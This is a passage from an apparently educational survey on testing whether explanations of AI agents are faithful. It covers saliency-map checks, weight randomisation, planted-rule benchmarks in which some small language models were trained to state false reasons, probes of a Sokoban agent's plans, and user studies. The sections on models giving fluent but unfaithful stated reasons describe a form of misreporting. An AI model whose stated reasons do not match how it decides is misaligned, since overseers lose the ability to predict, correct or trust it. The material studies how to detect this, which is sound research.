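Here n is the number of actions, and the sum runs over every action b. The table shows average scores over 1,000 screens of Ms. Pac-Man. Higher scores mean the preference returned faster.

| Saliency map | Screen covered in black | Screen covered in random noise |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Occlusion (hides one square patch at a time) | 1.23 | −0.52 |
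| RISE (hides many random areas) | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

SARFA did best when the cover was black, but did worse than a random map when the cover was noisy. When Huber and colleagues made new SARFA maps by blurring parts of the screen instead of blacking them out, the score with the noisy cover rose to 1.12, but the score with the black cover fell to about the level of a random map. Each map therefore shows how the agent reacts to one kind of alteration. In many Atari games, a black patch looks like empty background, while a patch of noise is unlike anything the agent has seen. These differences are a reason to change whole objects in ways that could really happen, as Atrey and colleagues did.

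A program can run such checks before anyone reads the explanation. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a system that explains agents in Crafter, an open-world survival game. The system can use several explanation tools, including SHAP, but its final verification step uses only tools that consult the agent's own decisions, such as one that edits the situation and runs the agent again. To score the explanation, a language model then reads it and predicts what the agent will do in a new situation. The explanation has to describe what is specific to that agent to score well, because the language model may already know how people usually play.

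Two networks that choose the same action for every input may still compute it differently, and testing them on more inputs cannot reveal this. The difference matters to an engineer who plans to modify or retrain the robot, because the two networks may respond differently to the same change, but not to someone who only wants to predict what the robot will do.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a network should depend on what that network has learned. Huber and colleagues tested this by replacing an agent's weights with random numbers, starting with the output layer and working back one layer at a time. After each step, they redrew the saliency map and compared it with the original using three similarity measures. A map that hardly changes once all the weights are random can't be showing how the trained network chooses actions.

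They tried five methods on 1,000 screens from each of four games. Two of the agents played well and two played badly. Most of the maps changed considerably, as they should. One method, Noise Sensitivity, hardly responded when the researchers randomised the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the choice of action. It blurs part of the screen and scores that part by the total change in all of the network's outputs:

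S = ½ Σ [Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)]²

The sum runs over all actions, and s′ is the blurred screen. Huber and colleagues think this formula picks up any general disturbance in the outputs. When they counted only the change in the chosen action's value, the maps depended much more on the output layer. Using black patches instead of blurring made little difference.

LIME also appeared to fail, but only on the similarity measure that compares edges. LIME divides the screen into patches and gives each a uniform shade, so the borders between patches stay in the same places whatever the network has learned. The researchers therefore doubt that high similarity on this measure means LIME ignores the network's weights.

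Designers could apply the same test to sentences. Wang and colleagues' program writes captions from the screen alone, so completely scrambling the agent's weights would not change them. Ehsan and colleagues' rationalisations also use the agent's move. A scrambled agent often moves differently, so the sentence would change even though it has no connection to the weights. A fair test would compare only situations in which the original and scrambled agents make the same move.

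Passing this test is weak evidence that an explanation is right. The Shapley values that gave the rescue robot's person and lamp equal credit would change if someone randomised the network, because the method calculates them from the network's actions. They would therefore pass the test, even though they credit a reading that the robot never uses.

### Planting a known rule

Testers rarely know the true reasons for a network's decisions, so they can't easily tell whether an explanation is correct. One solution is for testers to train a network to follow a rule they chose and see whether an explanation method can recover it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this with 720 small language models.

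Each model took ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy the car. A randomly chosen decision tree using one to four of the fields determined the correct answers. The team trained each model on 100,000 examples and kept only those that got more than 95% of their answers right. Some models also learned to state the true rule, some learned to state a false rule based on entirely different fields, and the rest learned to give no reason.

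GPT-5.1 then tried to work out each rule from ten of the model's answers and the output of one explanation method. GPT-4.1 applied the proposed rule to 90 other cases, and the table shows how often these predictions matched the model's answers. The last column gives an F1 score for the fields named in the proposed rule, which penalises both missing and extra fields.

| Information added to the ten answers | Accuracy, no stated reason | Accuracy, false reason | Accuracy, true reason | Right fields, no stated reason |
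|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.0% | 61.6% |
| The model's own words after "because" | 76.4% | 73.1% | 81.8% | 65.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 77.6% | 75.8% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.7% | 79.4% | 78.4% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 75.5% | 72.8% | 62.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 74.9% | 72.0% | 63.2% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 75.5% | 70.7% | 60.2% |

Gradients measure how much the answer would change if the network's representation of a field shifted slightly, and relevance patching scores each field in a related way. The logit lens translates values from the middle of the network into words. A sparse autoencoder splits those values into many features that people can label, and circuit tracing follows how such features affect one another.

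Asking the model for its reason worked best when the model had learned to give accurate reasons, and was worse than not asking when it had learned to give a false rule. Gradients and relevance patching helped in every condition because they do not rely on the model's stated reasons. The other methods based on the network's internals added almost nothing.

Even the best method recovered complicated rules poorly. For trees with four fields, relevance patching led to 60.8% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for the ten answers alone. It was much better than the answers alone for identifying which fields mattered (56.7% against 34.0%), but GPT-5.1 still couldn't reconstruct how the rule combined them. A sentence that only lists important features, such as "It looked at the light, the battery and the rubble", can therefore be true without telling a reader when the robot will dig.

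Zhong and colleagues also tried a program that worked without access to the model's internals. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten answers and combined their votes. Its accuracy was 77.1% when the model gave no reason and 78.5% when it gave a false one, about as good as the gradient methods. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped about as much as having access to the network.

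The team examined the scores each method gave to the fields to see why most methods failed. With relevance patching, whether the rule used a field accounted for 56% of the variation in scores. With the logit lens, it accounted for only 2%, while the field's identity accounted for 47%. The logit lens mostly showed that the network had registered a field, which is true of many fields that do not affect its answer.

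Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much looking inside a model can help. Let D be the example answers, V the model's stated reason, W the output of the explanation method, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I measures how much W adds to what someone can work out about Y from D, V and X. If W adds nothing, it can't improve the best possible prediction of Y. An apparent improvement would mean only that people hadn't made full use of the examples they already had.

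The exact scores are weak evidence about a robot with a camera, because these models received neatly labelled fields and learned simple rules from examples. The test's design is much easier to reuse. Engineers can train almost any network to follow a known rule, and a method that needs access to the network should have to outperform a careful reader of its behaviour. Gradients are available for most neural-network policies, but the logit lens requires a network with a vocabulary, and most game-playing agents can't generate text.

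To check for the rescue robot's fault, engineers could build a rule about lights into a network and give an explanation method only examples in which lights and people appear together. A method that changed each reading separately and measured the network's response could still show that the rule depends on lights, because changing the person reading would have no effect.

Planting a rule is useful only if the network follows it. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) planted rules in five decision-making models. The smallest followed them only 33.7% of the time, so an explanation that left out the rule would often have been correct. The four larger models followed them 88.4% to 96.5% of the time.

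The same paper has a medical example similar to that of the driver who had both a pass and cash. A patient has both a continuous seizure and signs of shock, and either is enough for the model to call for immediate treatment. Removing one word at a time made one of these causes look less important than it is, while methods that remove features in combination found both.

### Reading and altering internal values

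The most direct way to check a reason is to find it inside the network and change it there. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban. The agent's network has three layers, each with a memory that holds 32 numbers for every square of an 8-by-8 board, and it processes the board three times before each move. Its general design is the same as that of the network Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed channel by channel.

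The researchers suspected that the agent planned ahead, so they asked two questions about every square: from which direction will the agent next step onto it, and in which direction will the agent next push a box off it? The answer to each is up, down, left, right or never. Watching the rest of the game reveals the correct answers, which the board does not show directly.

To look for the answers in the network's memory, they used linear probes. A probe calculates a weighted sum for each possible answer k and picks the answer with the highest total:

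l_k = w_k · g

Here g is the set of 32 numbers for one square, and w_k is a set of 32 weights that the probe learns from examples. The team trained probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. A probe has only 160 weights, so it is too simple to solve the puzzle by itself. But the probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes given only the board, which suggests that the network had already computed where the agent would go.

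A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose someone trained a probe to find "person visible" in the rescue robot's network, using only records from training. The probe could succeed every time by reading the value for the light. Testing it in lit, empty rooms would reveal this. But a network with a camera might represent people separately from the light and still never use that information to choose its actions, much as the logit lens picked up fields that didn't affect the answer.

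Bush and colleagues therefore changed the memory to see whether the agent's behaviour followed. To make the network represent a square as having answer k, they added the probe's own weights to the numbers for that square:

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. In some puzzles the agent chose a path for itself, and in others it chose one for a box. The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares along the short route and the weights for a direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. There were 25 designs of each kind, each used in eight orientations, which gave 200 puzzles of each kind.

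Almost any disturbance might knock an agent off its usual path, so they also added random weights of similar size for comparison.

| Layer altered | Agent's path: probe's weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's path: probe's weights | Box's path: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

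The comparison with random weights matters most for the first layer, where the probe's weights redirected the box in 56.2% of puzzles and random weights did so in 31.5%. Results also varied widely between sets of random weights. In the other cases, the difference is large enough to be convincing. The board looked the same throughout, so the change in behaviour must have come from the altered memory.

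Other evidence fits the idea of a plan. The probes' predictions improved when the team made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, which gave the network 15 extra passes over the board. During training, the agent began to benefit from this extra time as the probes became more accurate. That is only a correlation, but the interventions provide direct evidence that the agent uses the information.

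This method shares the main weakness of a vocabulary written by an expert, because the researchers had to guess what to look for. If they had not thought to look for future pushes, no probe would have found them. They also leave open whether other agents in less tidy environments than Sokoban learn to plan in a similar way.

For the rescue robot, a tester could train separate probes for light and person, using situations in which only one of them is present. Adding the weights for "light off" while the lamp stays on should make the robot stop digging and explore, and adding those for "no person" should change nothing. The tester doesn't have to darken the room, but too strong an alteration could push the network into a state that never occurs naturally, just as a patch of noise can make its input unnatural.

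### What a list of features would leave out

A short feature-based explanation of one of the Sokoban agent's moves might be "It pushed the box up because the box was above it and the next square was free." This is true, since both conditions were necessary for the push. But both also hold at many moments when the agent does something else, and an observer can't learn from them where the box is going.

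Adding more features of the board wouldn't entirely solve the problem. A sufficient reason, as defined earlier, assumes that the current situation determines the action, but this agent's action also depends on its memory. The interventions changed its route even though the board stayed the same. A complete explanation also needs a statement about the plan, such as "it intends to push this box to the left-hand target".

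The explanation would also leave out routes the agent had considered and abandoned. In one example from Bush and colleagues, the network's plan first followed an attractive route that turned out to be impossible, then changed to a longer one. In another, the plan switched a box from one target to another. An observer who asks "why not the obvious way?" wants to hear about these changes. A newcomer probably doesn't need to know about the search itself, in which the network extends several routes at once from both the boxes and the targets.

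A plan that is hard to find inside a network can still be easy to show. Bush and colleagues draw the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, which form paths from boxes to targets. A newcomer could probably follow them after being told what an arrow means, without knowing what a probe is. The paths occasionally have gaps, so an explanation based on them should allow for a plan that is incomplete or still changing.

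### Agents that explain themselves

Some agents are language models, so people can ask them for their reasons directly. The answers come as sentences, which appeals to newcomers, but a model can state a false reason as fluently as a true one.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which treats an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model, puts that idea to the test. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model then predicts how the first will answer a similar question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the two rates of correct prediction, the score is

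NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If explanations raise correct predictions from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of a possible 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Explanations improved predictions for every model, with scores between 11.0% and 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

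Between roughly 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would drive on again.

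The paired questions came from real datasets and differed in at most two features. This avoids absurd combinations, such as medically impossible patients, but it means the test can miss a false reason if two features always occur together in the data, as lamps and people do in the rescue robot's training records.

Checking whether an agent's statements agree with each other has a similar limit. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) examines robot-control models that write out their reasoning before they act. It checks whether steps in that reasoning, such as a plan and the action that follows, are consistent. According to the paper, a model whose reasoning produces its actions must pass this check, but passing doesn't prove that the reasoning produces the actions. For example, a robot that is digging towards a lamp could still give the consistent reasoning "There is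 a person, so I must clear a path, so I will dig."

Testing whether the written reasoning affects the decision requires interfering with that reasoning. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a small language model that had to decide when to speak in a group conversation. The model can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first. Mendi and Bent used probes to find when the decision appeared in the network's internal values, and scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

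| Version of the model | Before any reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then decides | 0.664 | 0.976 |
| Trained to decide immediately | 0.997 | Does not reason |

A probe that saw only the text of the conversation scored 0.631 for the reasoning version, so the model's network contained hardly any sign of a decision before it began to reason. This is evidence that the model was not simply justifying a choice it had already made.

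Mendi and Bent also cut the reasoning short, which changed many decisions. Replacing the missing text with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Without proper reasoning, the model defaulted to speaking up almost every time, so these changes alone were not strong evidence that the content mattered. But keeping the first half of the real reasoning produced decisions closer to the original ones than using filler did. The content therefore had a modest but reliable effect, smaller than the first experiment suggested.

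The model's stated reasons for speaking, such as correcting a fact or defining a term, also seemed to form during the reasoning. Before the reasoning began, the network's internal values had little connection to the reason the model would later state. Afterwards they matched that reason well, but the network was by then processing the written reasoning too, so a probe could have picked up what the model had just written.

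A reason that forms during reasoning may still be true. If the reasoning helps produce the decision, the reason may have contributed to it. But it isn't a report of something the network represented before the reasoning began. The evidence is limited, because most of the tests used one small model on artificial conversations, and probes can't establish causes.

Making a model explain itself can change what it does. One model that reasoned before deciding whether to speak missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, while a version trained to decide immediately missed 7.9%. The immediate version also made better decisions overall but gave no reasons. An engineer who turns on reasoning to make an agent easier to explain may therefore be explaining a different, less capable policy.

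Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that language models can observe how they reach their answers, since the same process produces their explanations and all their other text. This conflicts with the finding that models explain themselves better than others can, but both could be right, because a model might have tendencies that shape both its answers and its explanations without being able to observe itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues also question many existing tests of faithfulness. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, and the same question can get different answers on different runs, so a changed answer doesn't always mean that the removed text was a reason for the original one. Running each version several times would at least show how much of the change is due to chance.

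### When an explanation is faithful enough

A common reply to all these tests is that an explanation needs to be only as faithful as its purpose requires. Zhang and colleagues defended their sentences this way. Herrewijnen and colleagues also want explanations to help people make decisions, but they argue that explanations must be faithful as well, because people can't safely act on unfaithful ones.

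The reply is reasonable when people use an explanation only to predict what an agent will do, someone has tested it in similar situations, and mistakes would do little harm. For example, a visitor to the training building who hears that the rescue robot digs its way to people will know when to step away from the rubble.

The case for accepting a reason that the network doesn't use is much weaker when someone wants to repair the agent. If the robot passes an injured person in a dark room, an engineer who believes that the robot goes to people will probably start by checking how well it detects them. But even a perfect detector would make no difference, because the network doesn't use the detector's output.

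A high average accuracy can also hide who is harmed by the mistakes, as with the three-leaf tree that ignored the battery. Suppose that in 1% of the situations the robot visits, the battery is fine and either a lamp or a person is present, but not both. The tree that tests for a person would predict the robot's action correctly 99% of the time, but its errors would include every case in which the robot has enough charge to help a visible person in the dark and passes them by.

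The frequency can change suddenly when the robot goes somewhere new. For example, after an earthquake cuts the power to a building, no lamps are on. A rescue team that trusts the explanation would send the robot in to find survivors, but the robot would only explore and recharge, never clearing rubble or rescuing anyone.

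## Testing the explanation on people

Someone could have caught the rescue team's mistake before the earthquake by showing the team a picture of an injured person in a dark room and asking what the robot would do. Researchers seldom ask such questions. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a study with people. A useful test needs a question with a right answer that people can't easily give without the explanation.

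### What to ask people to do

Gyevnar and Towers compare several tasks that researchers can set.

| Task | What participants do | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict what the agent will do next | Often easy to guess; impractical with very many actions; reveals little about a long run |
| Goal | Pick the agent's overall goal from a list | Needs a separate trained agent for each goal |
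| Sub-goal | Pick what the agent is trying to do over its next few actions | Nobody agrees on how to establish the right answer |
| Changed situation | Find a change that would alter the agent's action | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computation; some explanations give away the answer |
| Teamwork | Complete a task with the agent | A team can succeed without any explanation |

Predicting the next action is the easiest task to run, because researchers only have to choose situations and record what the agent does. But when the rescue robot faces rubble with a lamp and a person nearby, almost anyone would guess that it will dig. The task also doesn't suit explanations that mention the next action, since participants could repeat it. Researchers can make the task harder by asking for the next several actions, or for the one the agent rates worst.

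For the goal task, researchers train several agents in the same environment with different rewards, and treat the reward each agent trained on as the correct answer. This answer can be wrong, because an agent can learn a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. The rescue robot earned its reward by rescuing people, so researchers would mark "it goes to lamps" as a mistake even though it is true. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin would cause the same problem. Researchers therefore need to watch each agent in unusual situations before they treat its reward as its goal.

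Sub-goals suit long tasks better, but researchers usually have to label them by hand. This is easier in some games, such as Sokoban, where researchers can see from the rest of the game which target each box ends up on.

The most direct way to expose a false belief about the rescue robot is to ask participants what would make it stop digging. They could choose between removing the person and switching off the lamp, and researchers could check the answer by running the robot in the changed situation. The question would be useless if the explanation had already given participants the answer, as "With the light off, it would explore" does.

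When a person and an agent work as a team, researchers can measure the score, the time taken, or how often the two get in each other's way. These conflicts matter in practice but are hard to count. A skilled person may also do well by ignoring the agent. Response times are easy to record in any of these tasks, but they vary so much between people that they are weak evidence by themselves.

### Identifying Ms. Pac-Man's goal

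Towers and colleagues used the goal task to compare four kinds of explanation. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with its own reward:

- Eat dots: 1 point for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: 1 point for each pill, and for each ghost eaten while a pill makes it edible.
- Survive: half a point for each time step alive.
- Lose a life: minus half a point for each time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

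One hundred people, recruited online from North America and the UK, each received £5. Participants had to answer at least one of two introductory questions correctly to continue. Everyone then saw all four kinds of explanation in random order, with four questions on each. For every question, they chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. The median participant took about 14 minutes.

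One explanation was a video of the agent continuing to play from a similar moment in its training. Another used text and a chart to show the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The other two covered only the next action. One was a sentence that named the action, and the other was a saliency map made with SARFA, which scores how much each part of the screen affects the chosen action.

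| Explanation | Correct answers | People with 3 or 4 correct out of 4 | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |
| Guessing | 25% | about 5 | |

To judge these percentages, we need to know how far luck alone could move them. Each method received 400 answers. If everyone guessed and all the answers were independent, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the result and 25%, would be

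√(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 percentage points. The saliency maps are then only about one standard error below guessing, and the sentences less than two above it. Neither result is clearly different from chance. The expected rewards are more than four standard errors above it, and the videos about thirteen.

The answers were not independent, because each person gave four for each method. Someone who misunderstood the saliency maps would probably get several questions wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, each person's four answers would be all right or all wrong, so the 400 answers would carry no more information than 100, and the standard error would double to 4.3 points. Scores for the videos would still be far above chance, but scores for the expected rewards would be only 2.3 standard errors above it. The real standard error is probably closer to 2.2 points, because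 67 people got at least one saliency question right, and about 68 would have done so if everyone had guessed independently on each question.

### Why one goal raised the score

One goal raised the 34.9% average for expected rewards. People recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three. Only that agent ever expected negative rewards, so participants could identify it from a minus sign. To tell the other goals apart, they had to work out what the number and frequency of positive rewards meant. This also explains why 87 people got at least one of these questions right but only 9 got three or more.

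Sentences about the next action had a similar peak, at 46.5% for the agent that was trying to survive. People's guessing habits probably explain part of this peak. They chose "survive" in 144 of the 400 answers across all the agents, and choosing it that often without any information would give 36% correct for the surviving agent. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots, not die. Such a preference can't raise the overall score, because the study used each goal equally often, but it would distort the results of a study that tested only agents with sensible goals.

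The saliency maps misled people so consistently that the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. People most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots (37 answers out of 100). Towers and colleagues point out that a saliency map can reveal a goal only if the viewer and the network agree about which parts of the screen matter for it. A bright ghost, for example, could mean that the agent is hunting it, fleeing from it or trying to run into it.

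Even with the videos, people confused agents whose goals led to similar play. For the agent that ate dots, 46% of answers were "energy pills and ghosts" and only about 41% were correct. Accuracy was highest, at 69.3%, for the agent whose goal was energy pills and ghosts.

The success of the videos is also hard to interpret. They show what the agent does, so people may have worked out the goal just by watching, as they might with any recording of the game. The study had no group without explanations and no group that watched ordinary clips. The closest thing to a control was the sentence naming the next action, which Gyevnar and Towers suggest could serve as a baseline because it describes the agent without explaining it.

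### Confidence and understanding

People were far too confident. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, and 24% of those answers were correct. For sentences about the next action, they were very confident 48 times and right in 21% of cases. Confidence was a reasonable guide only for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones. (The five very unconfident answers, four of them correct, are too few to matter.)

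People's ratings of their own understanding were also a poor guide to how well they did. They felt they understood the sentences almost as well as the videos, but did far worse with the sentences. They gave their lowest ratings to the expected rewards, which produced the second-highest accuracy. As in the earlier study of the self-driving car, a designer who relied on the ratings would have chosen a less helpful explanation.

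Opinions and performance do sometimes agree. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which deals with several agents working together, the explanations improved people's ratings as well as their answers to questions. But no one could have told from the ratings alone whether the answers had improved too.

Towers and colleagues list other faults in their own study. Some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, and the study did not test whether people were still paying attention after the opening checks. The agents also sometimes pursued their own goals poorly. These faults would all lower accuracy, so better instructions and better-trained agents might have raised scores, but the faults would not justify the overconfidence.

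### Working with an agent

Explanations may also change what people do when an agent advises them or works beside them. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) had 286 people read short stories about imaginary people and answer multiple-choice questions with suggestions from a virtual robot. One group received only the suggestions. The other seven groups each also received one type of explanation, such as a decision tree, similar past cases, or a sentence about what would have changed the answer. The robot's suggestions were wrong for 5 of the 14 main questions.

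The type of explanation made no significant difference to how many questions people answered correctly, how long they took, how much they trusted the robot or how often they followed its advice. It did affect how they rated the explanations. On a survey scored from 30 to 210, sentences about what would have changed the answer averaged 177, suggestions alone 158 and tables of probabilities 145.

People who gave higher ratings also answered slightly more questions correctly, and Silva and colleagues take this as a sign that explainability improves performance. The correlation is weak (0.15), and performance could instead have affected the ratings, since participants saw their running score and those doing well may have rated the robot more generously. If explanations had improved performance much, the groups that received them should have outscored the group that didn't.

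The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and when the robot was wrong, their explanation supported the wrong answer. The study therefore shows how people respond to well-written explanations, but it didn't test whether a real network's explanations would have revealed its mistakes. With about 36 people per group, it could also have missed small effects.

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied people who worked with an agent to build a house in Minecraft. The agent gathered materials and made parts. The person could also gather materials but had to do all the building. The agent either gave no explanation, showed a short phrase about its current decision, or showed its decision tree with the active path highlighted.

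In a preliminary study, 48 people watched recordings that stopped every two minutes for questions. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand how the agent made decisions, but only the tree significantly helped them predict the agent's next action.

Another 30 people, who had all played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, then built the house with the agent three times, once under each condition. Paleja and colleagues divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices based on how long each person took to build the house alone. Novices finished faster with the short phrases than with no explanation or with the tree. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the agent also displayed a tree for its guess about what they were doing.

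The researchers think experts already expected roughly what a cooperative agent would do, so reading about it took more time than it saved. Reading the tree also took novices more time than it saved. The tree helped people predict the agent when the game stopped for questions, but it didn't help novices who had to keep building. Yet participants as a whole rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent with no explanation.

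These groups were small, and the researchers divided them after collecting the data. The novices were experienced enough to know the controls, so a true newcomer might struggle even with short phrases. The agent ran on hand-written decision trees with only four end points each.

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, instead used a trained agent with a two-level policy to play Overcooked, the kitchen game described earlier. At every time step, the upper level chose one of twelve subtasks, such as placing an onion in the pot, and the lower level chose the movements. The explanations announced the current subtask, so they came directly from the computation that guided the agent's movements. To avoid a constant stream of messages, the system gave explanations only at useful moments, such as when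 the person was in the way, and at most once every six seconds.

Each of 38 people played four 80-second games. Fourteen had no explanations, 14 saw them as text and 10 heard them.

| | No explanation | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per game | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

The differences in score and improvement were not significant. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster, but the announcements may instead have got in the way at first, and people then caught up. If each group improved steadily, the averages imply that the audio group went from about 99 points to 133, while the group without explanations went from about 118 to 132. The study was too small to show which explanation is right, since it could reliably detect only large effects.

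The weaker bond in the audio group was significant. One participant who read the text noticed that the agent would announce one thing and then do another. Each announcement was true when made, but the upper level could choose a different subtask a moment later. People treat "I'll serve the soup" as a commitment, but this agent couldn't make one. Text was easier to ignore, and one participant didn't notice it until the last game. The quality of the computer voice, which varied between browsers, may also have put people off.

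Most of these participants were experienced gamers, who rated their familiarity with games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. The result is therefore little evidence about newcomers or less skilled players like those who benefited from short phrases in Minecraft.

### How to run a test

Suppose a designer wants to test whether the sentence "Unless its battery is low, it clears rubble wherever a light is on" prepares people to work near the rescue robot. The most informative test uses rooms where the obvious guess is wrong. In each room below, the battery is not low and there is rubble ahead, and participants predict whether the robot will dig.

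| Room | Does it dig? | Someone who believes it follows lights | Someone who believes it follows people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and person | Yes | Right | Right |
| Neither | No | Right | Right |
| Light, nobody there | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Person, no light | No | Right | Wrong |

Someone who believes that the robot follows people gets half of these questions right, the same as someone tossing a coin. If nine out of ten questions used the first two kinds of room, that person would score 90%. The designer therefore has to report scores for the last two kinds of room separately.

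The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose a task that matches what people will have to do. Someone standing near the robot needs to predict whether it will dig, while someone deciding where to send it needs to know what would stop it.
2. Check that participants understand the instructions before dividing them into groups. Silva and colleagues required five correct answers out of five. If the designer instead removes people after they have seen an explanation, a confusing explanation will lose its weakest readers and look better than it is.
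3. Assign people at random to the true explanation, no explanation or a misleading one. The group with no explanation shows what people would guess anyway. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) used a similar design for directions through a map, with 50 people who received none and 150 who received directions that a model had ranked as good, medium or bad.
4. Make the misleading explanation as long and fluent as the true one, for example by replacing "a light is on" with "a person is visible". If both groups do equally well in the last two rooms, people aren't using the content of the explanation. If the misled group does worse than the group with no explanation, a false reason is doing harm, as the 29-person study of language-model explanations hinted.
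5. Include an agent with an unusual goal, such as the Ms. Pac-Man agent that tried to die. For the rescue robot, this could be the robot imagined earlier that really does dig to reach people, and participants would have to tell the two apart from their explanations.
6. Count people as well as answers. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) compared 400 judgements with the 25% expected from guessing, but they came from only 20 people, so the true uncertainty could be much larger than the test assumed.
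7. Record confidence with every answer, and look for people who are sure and wrong. They are the ones most likely to walk into danger.

People make assumptions about objects they recognise, and a designer can remove these by disguising the objects. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) replaced mud with yellow squares and recharging stations with green hexagons, so that participants had to learn what each one meant from the robot's behaviour. Disguising the lamps and people in the rescue-robot test would measure how much the explanation conveys by itself. But the final test should use recognisable objects, because a naive observer in a real building sees a real person, and the explanation has to overcome what the observer assumes about a rescue robot.

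The number of participants depends on the size of the effect that matters. Suppose 50% of people would answer a question about a dark room correctly without an explanation, and the designer hopes to raise that to 70%. With one such question per person, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.2² ≈ 90

people in each group. Small studies can look much more decisive than they are. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, gave eight experienced players of strategy games a diagram of causes and effects in a game, and all eight predictions made with it were correct. Without it, four out of eight were. If each player made one prediction each way, four of them did better with the diagram and none did worse. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so luck remains a plausible explanation,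 and the researchers themselves call the study exploratory.

After the test, the designer should tell the misled group how the robot really chooses its actions, especially if any of them will work near it.
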